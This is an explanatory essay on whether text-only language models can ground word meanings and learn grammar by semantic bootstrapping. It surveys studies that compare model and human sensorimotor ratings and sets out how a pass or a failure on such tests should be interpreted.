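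Ramidi and Scharp survey studies that did this with real models. In one, Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language models without any paired examples. They matched every category correctly in some small tests with ten categories, and a classifier built on the method correctly labelled 51.1% of the images in a standard collection, against 10% for guessing. Aho and colleagues simulated a child who already knows a few words. Their program matched two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with word-picture pairs it had been given. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, against 50% for guessing. Brett Roads and Bradley Love found that matching gets easier as the number of concepts grows, presumably because each item then has more relations to identify it by.

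So patterns among words in text resemble patterns in how things look, at least for the visible objects that dominate these tests. Ramidi and Scharp think this is because people write "mountain" and "trail" together when they have met mountains and trails together. They suggest that the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, may be enough to ground words. An octopus with a camera could use this resemblance to work out what a coconut looks like, even if it had never seen one.

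But that octopus has a camera. In the studies, too, the researchers supplied the vision model and the program that found the match, while the language model had only one half of the table. The results show that someone with both halves can connect them, not that the language model has done so. Ramidi and Scharp may not need it to, since on their account the causes of the pattern help ground the meaning. That brings them closer to Mandelkern and Linzen than the talk of geometry suggests.

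They also raise two other doubts. The methods that turn data into vectors have a lot in common, which may create some of the similarity, and all the data come from humans on Earth. They reject the stronger claim, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models are converging on the structure of reality. Dragons don't exist, yet "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese text, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents.

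The correspondence assumption matters more for this requirement than for any of the others. If it holds, a model that has sorted nouns from verbs has a coarse copy of the division between things and actions. Otherwise, the model has learned only about words. The model doesn't need perception, as long as the people who wrote the text had it.

### What text conveys about the senses

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), computer scientist Ellie Pavlick proposed testing part of this dispute empirically. If an ungrounded model's concepts don't differ measurably from a grounded model's, there is little reason to claim grounding matters for the question being studied. If they do differ, data from people can show which is the better model of the mind.

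The largest comparison with people is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave four language models the same instructions that thousands of people had followed to rate about 4,442 English words. Some questions were about a word's emotional tone or how easy it is to imagine. Others were about how much people experience a concept such as "flower" by smelling or through actions of the torso. Each model rated the words four times.

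People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's ratings were less similar to an individual's than one individual's were to another's. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model was further away:

| Model | Learned from | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Motor features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
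| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the human level on a sensory or motor feature. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives correlations with the average human ratings for the OpenAI models, where 1 would mean that the model and people ranked the words identically:

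| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the word is | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the features most closely related to vision in people's ratings, and the researchers link this to its training on images. The link is plausible but uncertain, because OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ, and Gemini, which also learned from images, did not match people on any sensory feature.

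A model with a weak score may still have the information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports another group's finding that further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's ratings. The training might bring out something the model had already learned from text, or teach it how people answer such questions. In both cases the improvement comes from what people have reported about their senses, so it wouldn't satisfy Harnad.

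In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract words by repeating two experiments in which people list whatever comes to mind for a word. For "art", someone might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into kinds, such as sensory and motor experience, emotion, social life, and association with other words. For each kind, they checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from each model.

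The correlation between models and people was at most 0.38 in the first experiment (293 nouns) and 0.37 in the second (235 words). Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97 in the first and 0.92 in the second. Models gave too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states, and bigger models did no better. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

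The human figures come from comparing group averages, which smooth out individual differences, so one person would presumably score lower too. Another difference is that people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models saw English translations. But the second experiment gave much the same result, and so did a check in which two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand.

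When the same 21 models rated words directly, as in Xu and colleagues' study, the best correlation was 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words common to both kinds of task, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when rating and 31.8% when listing. So the models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion or touch when asked, but they don't draw on this as people do when the task doesn't ask for it. Some of the gap comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Versions without this training were moderately closer to people, though they still relied too heavily on word associations. Models that had learned from images also showed the gap.

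These studies can't settle whether Harnad or Mandelkern and Linzen are right, because a perfect score would be compatible with either view. They do show where text is a poor substitute for the senses. Text conveys how pleasant a thing is very well, but it conveys how the legs are involved rather poorly. Semantic bootstrapping requires much less knowledge than this, since a child only has to know that kicking is an action to classify "kick" as a verb.

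### The distributional paradox

Text alone does better in other comparisons. Qiu (2025) reports that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting words alone, and that the resulting representations capture people's judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity. A much simpler method had already done surprisingly well in 1997, when Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais built word vectors from counts of how often each word appeared in each document. Their program answered 64.4% of the synonym questions on an English test, about as many as non-native applicants to English-speaking universities.

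Models without senses or bodies capture a great many facts about meaning, yet lack what many theories regard as its basis. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) call this the distributional paradox in *Distributional Semantics*. A model made only of word vectors is like Harnad's dictionary. Looking up "cat" leads to "cats", "dog" and "kitten", and nothing in it would help anyone recognise a cat.

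In the 1990s, Martin Redington, Nick Chater and colleagues analysed speech to children. They recorded which common words occurred within two places of each of the 1,000 most frequent words, and grouped the words by these counts. The groups resembled nouns, verbs and other categories, and one small group consisted of foods and "playdough". Young children eat playdough, so parents talk about it in some of the ways they talk about food. The grouping accurately reflects how parents talk, but a child who has tasted both playdough and pasta is better able to tell them apart.

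Contreras Kallens and Christiansen resolve the paradox by separating the meaning of a word from the concepts in a speaker's head. Following the philosopher Peter Strawson, they treat meaning as general directions for using a word, and referring as something people do with the word. The directions are public, and models recover them from the record of how people have used words. Each person's ability to apply them to an actual cat depends on senses, memories and a body, which the models don't have. On this view, a model of meaning doesn't have to explain how an individual refers, just as a theory of aerodynamics doesn't have to explain how engineers design aircraft.

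Contreras Kallens and Christiansen also explain why the public patterns of language contain so much about the world. Languages change as people learn and use them, and because those people have bodies, their experience shapes the patterns over many generations. Language becomes partly "grounded by proxy", so a learner who studies only the patterns gets some of the benefit. Pinker's two assumptions fit into different parts of this account. The match between nouns and things is in the public patterns, which a text-only model can learn. Perceiving what someone is talking about is an ability of the individual speaker, and Contreras Kallens and Christiansen don't claim that a model of those patterns has it.

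## Interpreting a pass or a failure

Suppose a text-only model passes every part of the test. Agents and subjects line up in its training text, probes find both categories in its activations, and it gives invented verbs the grammar that suits their meanings. Models of the same design learn agreement better from the matched corpus than from the flattened one. Such a model uses the correspondence between meaning and grammar, much as Pinker's child does. Its words might still be ungrounded, because it learned that correspondence from text written by people who had already done the perceiving.

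### What a pass shows

Someone who watches a dog chase a cat and writes "the dog chased the cat" has identified the agent by looking, and has put it first because English does. Over millions of sentences, nouns for things that act often come before verbs. A model that picks up this pattern predicts words better, and it can learn the link between acting and coming before the verb without any contact with dogs.

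If every word in the corpus were replaced with a nonsense string, always the same string for the same word, "the dog chased the cat" might become "ta mib sorp ta lun". A model that receives words as arbitrary tokens would learn the same things from the nonsense as from the English, and would pass a translated test just as often. The artificial text in *Collocational bootstrapping* paired nouns and verbs in ways that described nothing anyone had seen, yet some of the models still learned to find the subject. If words inherit their reference from the people who used them, the English words do refer, but that depends on the history of the text, which the test doesn't measure.

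A pass can also come from a cue that has little to do with grammar. In *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind*, the philosopher Gabe Dupre (2022) describes a simple statistical model that Reali and Christiansen published in 2005. It preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", so it seemed to have learned from word statistics alone how English forms questions. Kam and colleagues showed in 2008 that it was relying on the word pairs "who is" and "that is", which were frequent in its corpus because of sentences unrelated to the rule, such as "who is that?" and "that is a horse". Without this cue, the model did far worse.

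Easy test items hide such shortcuts. When Hobbs and McCoy used familiar subject-verb pairs and made the nouns in each sentence all singular or all plural, their models scored at or near 100% whatever the statistics of the training text. Only sentences whose nouns differed in number revealed which models had learned the wrong rule. In the picture tests in *Reframing linguistic bootstrapping as joint inference using visually-grounded grammar induction models*, a learner that had never seen the verb "climb" could match "Mike is happily climbing the pink slide" to the right picture by looking for a happy face. A pass is therefore weak evidence until the model has also passed items on which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

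### Five places where the link can be missing

A failure is harder to interpret than a pass because it has more possible causes. The match between meaning and grammar may be missing from the language itself or from the training text, or the model may not have learned it. The model may also have learned the match but not use it, or the test may have failed to detect it.

| Where the trouble is | What a researcher would see | Check that separates it from the others | Bearing on grounding |
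|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | Meaning predicts grammar poorly in the training text | Count other text in the same language. If the link is strong there, retrain the model on that text | None: the model never had the pattern to learn |
| The language | Meaning predicts grammar poorly in every sample of the language | Recount with finer categories, then give native speakers the invented-word items and see whether they use the link | None: the speakers' own words are grounded |
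| The measurement | One method finds nothing and another finds the link, or people fail the items too | Run the test on people, and on a model trained on artificial text with a perfect link | None until someone repairs the test |
| The model | The corpus has the link and people pass, but by every method the model does no better than an untrained copy | Train on more text, then train a copy with a meaning signal | Some, if only the copy with the signal learns the link |
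| The model's use of the link | Probes find agents and subjects, but the model ignores the link when it meets an invented word | Alter the representation of the agent inside the model and see whether its choice of grammar changes | Little: the model has the information but gets its grammar another way |

It makes sense to work down the table, because counting words and testing people cost less than retraining a model or altering its insides.

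The language row is the easiest to get wrong. In the simplified Hindi example, a researcher who looked only at the overall figure, without separating perfective verbs from the rest, would conclude that Hindi lacks the link. They might then excuse a model that had failed to learn a perfectly regular pattern.

A learner can fail a test based on a researcher's categories even if its own categories work. In Portelance and colleagues' experiments, the learner that began with grammar alone did badly when they compared its phrases with an automatic parser's. They also gave it 1,436 sentences with verbs that were new to it and asked it to choose the right picture from two. On that test, it caught up with the other learners once it had access to pictures. Portelance and colleagues suggest that it didn't need the parser's structures, as long as it gave different structures to sentences with and without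 an object.

A model may lack the link simply because it is too small or has read too little. The failure bears on grounding only if more text doesn't help and a meaning signal does. Yedetore and Kim's artificial language without plurals comes closest to meeting this condition, but the result concerns only one rule, which one kind of network failed to learn from one text.

A finished model that has the link but ignores it hasn't necessarily failed, because on Pinker's account children can also stop using the semantic clues. A model might likewise use the link early in training and drop it later, so a researcher has to run the check on copies saved during training. The adults who learned Gropen and colleagues' invented verbs still used meaning to choose the direct object, so people presumably don't stop using the clues altogether.

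### Tracing one failure

To illustrate the checks with invented numbers, suppose a researcher trains a small model on company reports and gives it 100 items. Half describe a new kind of object and half a new kind of action, each with its own made-up word. For each item, the model compares a sentence that uses the word as a noun, such as "She saw two daxes", with one that uses it as a verb, such as "She daxed again". Guessing would get about 25 of the 50 items of each kind right.

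| | Noun sentence for an object | Verb sentence for an action |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on company reports | 48 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| English-speaking adults | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Same design, trained on conversation | 47 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

The model does well on objects but is close to guessing on actions. The adults do well on both, so the descriptions make sense to people. The researcher then counts the action words in the reports and finds that 57% are verbs, as in the formal prose described earlier. The model chose the verb sentence for 56% of the actions, so its answers closely follow its text.

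Feijoo and colleagues' counts of speech to children show that English has the link. When the researcher retrains the same design on the same amount of conversation instead of company reports, the score on actions rises to 43. The items therefore work on models as well as on people, a model of this size can learn the link, and the earlier low score came from training on company reports.

Some doubt remains because conversation differs from company reports in many other ways, such as its shorter sentences and more common words. The researcher could test the diagnosis by editing the reports so that more actions appear as verbs, for example changing "the destruction of the bridge delayed the evacuation" to "the flood destroyed the bridge, which delayed the evacuation". If the score on actions rises after that edit alone, the diagnosis is fairly secure.

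If the model trained on conversation had also scored 28, the corpus would not have been the cause. The researcher would then train a model on artificial text in which every action word is a verb. If that model also failed, the problem would be the test items, perhaps because their descriptions confuse models but not people. If it passed, the likely explanation would be that a model of this size couldn't learn the link between verbs and actions from ordinary English.

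None of this is evidence about grounding. But a judge who saw only the first row of the table might have reported that a model without a body can't tell that words for actions are verbs.

### How far a result should move the odds

A judge who doesn't know how a model was trained might hope to work out from its score whether it is grounded. Let "grounded" mean here that the model learned through the kind of sensory contact that Harnad requires. The judge starts with some odds that the model is grounded, and the result multiplies them:

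odds after = odds before × P(result | grounded) / P(result | ungrounded)

Suppose a grounded model passes 95% of the time and an ungrounded one 90%. If the judge starts at even odds, a pass moves the odds that the model is grounded to 0.95/0.90, or about 51:49, so the judge learns almost nothing. A failure moves them to 0.05/0.10, or 1:2, so the judge should now think the model is twice as likely to be ungrounded as grounded. But at even odds only 7.5% of tests end in failure, so the judge will usually get the uninformative result.

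Repeating the test adds evidence slowly. If the tests were independent, reaching odds of 3:1 would take 21 passes in a row, and offsetting one failure would take 13. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a model that learned the link from its text would tend to pass all of them for the same reason.

The calculation also assumes that both kinds of model had the same chance to learn. If a model fails because its corpus lacks the link, a grounded model with that corpus would probably fail too. The two probabilities are then about equal, and the odds don't change. Evaluators therefore need to diagnose a failure before they calculate the odds.

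Some changes would make the test more informative. These figures are assumed as well:

| Version of the test | Grounded model passes | Ungrounded model passes | Odds after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90% | 19:18 | 1:2 |
| Fewer faulty items | 99% | 90% | 11:10 | 1:10 |
| Textual cues removed | 80% | 30% | 8:3 | 2:7 |

Repairing faulty items makes a failure much stronger evidence that a model is ungrounded, because grounded models then hardly ever fail. It does almost nothing to make a pass stronger evidence of grounding. For a pass to be informative, ungrounded models have to fail often, which requires items that can be solved with perception but not from text alone. Making the items harder for both kinds of model doesn't help, because if both passed half the time, neither result would change the odds that a model is grounded.

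Hobbs and McCoy's artificial text suggests a way to widen the gap between models trained with and without grounding. Their text-only models often chose the wrong noun when each verb's possible subjects were equally likely. A researcher could train one model on that text alone and another on the same text with drawings that show who is singing, which would give the second model a way to find the subject that the first lacks. Kuribayashi and Baldwin's models gained from simple drawings but not from photographs, so the real gap could be far smaller than the 50 points assumed in the table. Testing after a small amount of training should also widen the gap, since a text-only model may eventually find the rule without the drawings.

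Another option is to ask about things that text conveys poorly, such as how much an action involves the legs. This would separate the two kinds of model better than a grammar test does, but it would no longer test semantic bootstrapping, which requires much less knowledge.

This assumes the judge is unsure whether the model has grounded meaning. Someone who knows the model is text-only and accepts Harnad's requirement starts with odds of zero that it does, and no test result can change them.

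### Grammar without perception

A critic can accept that a text-only model passes and still argue that it has learned something different from what people learn. On Pinker's account, children get into grammar through perceived meaning, so their grammar rests on it. The model has never perceived anything, so whatever it has in place of a category of nouns must rest on something else. On this view, better scores would only make the model a closer imitation.

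This argument is stronger under Braine's theory than under Pinker's. Pinker thought children have the category of noun from the start, so two learners could work out which words belong to it in different ways. Braine proposed that the category grows out of the structure of thought, which would mean a person's nouns depend on concepts that the model never had.

Others have argued for the same conclusion without relying on perception. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* (2023) argues that the similarities between human language and a model's output are purely functional, because the two are produced in different ways. In *Learning Language is Harder Than You Think*, written when GPT-3 was current, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares language models to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go extremely well but gives no insight into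 how people learn it.

Dupre thinks that children impose structure on the speech they hear rather than extract it. His best evidence is that about a third of the English-speaking children whom Thornton and Crain tested in the 1990s said things like "Who do you think who is in the box?" Adults don't say this in English, so the children can't have copied it, but German allows questions of this form. A model trained to predict English text would have little reason to make the same mistake. The mistake is good evidence that children bring something to language that isn't in the speech around them. It isn't in what they see either, since nothing about a box would put a second "who" in the question. So if Dupre is right, a camera wouldn't give a model what it lacks, and his argument can't support the claim that grammar rests on perception.

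The critic's argument fails because the word "rests" is unjustified. Pinker's hypothesis is about how children start learning grammar, and Abend and colleagues also present it as a proposal about acquisition. It doesn't follow that a word is a noun because of how the child first identified it as one. Pinker's own examples are evidence against this, since "situation" is as much a noun as "dog", although no child perceives a situation. In Braine's theory, too, most of an adult's nouns may have entered the category because of how they are used in sentences.

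The critic is right that the model took a different route. Zhu and colleagues found that their models depended on sentence structure for verbs much as people do. They say this shows an alignment in the information used, but leave open whether the learning mechanism is the same. If Braine is right about people, the difference in route might show up in early mistakes. A learner that starts from meaning should sometimes take "bath" for a verb because bathing is an action, while a learner that starts from word patterns should make mistakes that follow those patterns. Such mistakes would be evidence about how each learned, but wouldn't show that either one's words were ungrounded.

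### What the models imply for Pinker's hypothesis

Steven Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that language models undermine strong claims that language is innate. A similar argument against semantic bootstrapping would show only that a learner with as much text as these models can learn grammar without perceiving meaning. It couldn't show that children learn grammar that way.

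The models do weaken Pinker's objection that learning from word patterns alone is circular, since they evidently avoid the circularity. But evidence from children also supports semantic bootstrapping. Portelance and colleagues mention that children's first nouns tend to name physical objects, their first verbs actions, and their first adjectives qualities that are easy to see. Language models don't affect that evidence, although it is indirect, since children might talk about objects and actions first simply because those interest them.

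Pinker also gave meaning a narrower role than his critics sometimes suppose. In the 2009 edition of his book, he wrote that children always give priority to analysing word patterns, and that semantic bootstrapping explains how they know which patterns to examine. A language model doesn't need to choose, because it can track an enormous number of patterns at once, but it needs a great deal of text to learn this way.

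Pinker's main point about language models has been how much text they need, though he didn't mention semantic bootstrapping in either of two recent interviews. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he called ChatGPT capable of astonishing feats, "but not in the manner of the human mind". He calculated that a person would need 15,000 years to get through half a trillion words at three words a second for eight hours a day. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), he put the figure at 30,000 years.

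He told Cowen that the models could do more than he would have guessed, and that his intuitions might be useless at that scale. He asked whether cognitive scientists had been wrong to think that the mind needs rules and mental models, or whether language models were doing something human-like in a very different way. He leaned towards the second answer, partly because of the amount of text they are trained on and partly because they make things up. The second reason has little to do with grammar, since a model can invent a fact in a grammatical sentence.

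He came closer to the perception assumption when he described the vectors that models use for words as a "backhanded indirect representation of meaning", based on the contexts in which a word typically occurs. If he is right, a text-only model has something in place of the meaning that Pinker's child gets from the scene. But those contexts include the grammatical ones, so the model can't use the vectors as an independent clue to grammar the way a child can use the sight of a dog.

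The argument from quantity is strong against the largest models, some of which have trained on ten trillion words or more. Those would take over 300,000 years to hear at Pinker's rate. The argument is much weaker against small models. The child-directed speech that Zhu and colleagues used is about 10 million tokens. At three words a second for eight hours a day, that is roughly four months of listening, or about a year and a half counting all five passes the models made through it. With this little text, text-only models learn some grammar and miss a good deal, as Padovani and colleagues' models did with subject-verb agreement. Perceived meaning might explain why children do better with so little, but children also have a human brain, a speaker who responds to them, and several years to practise.
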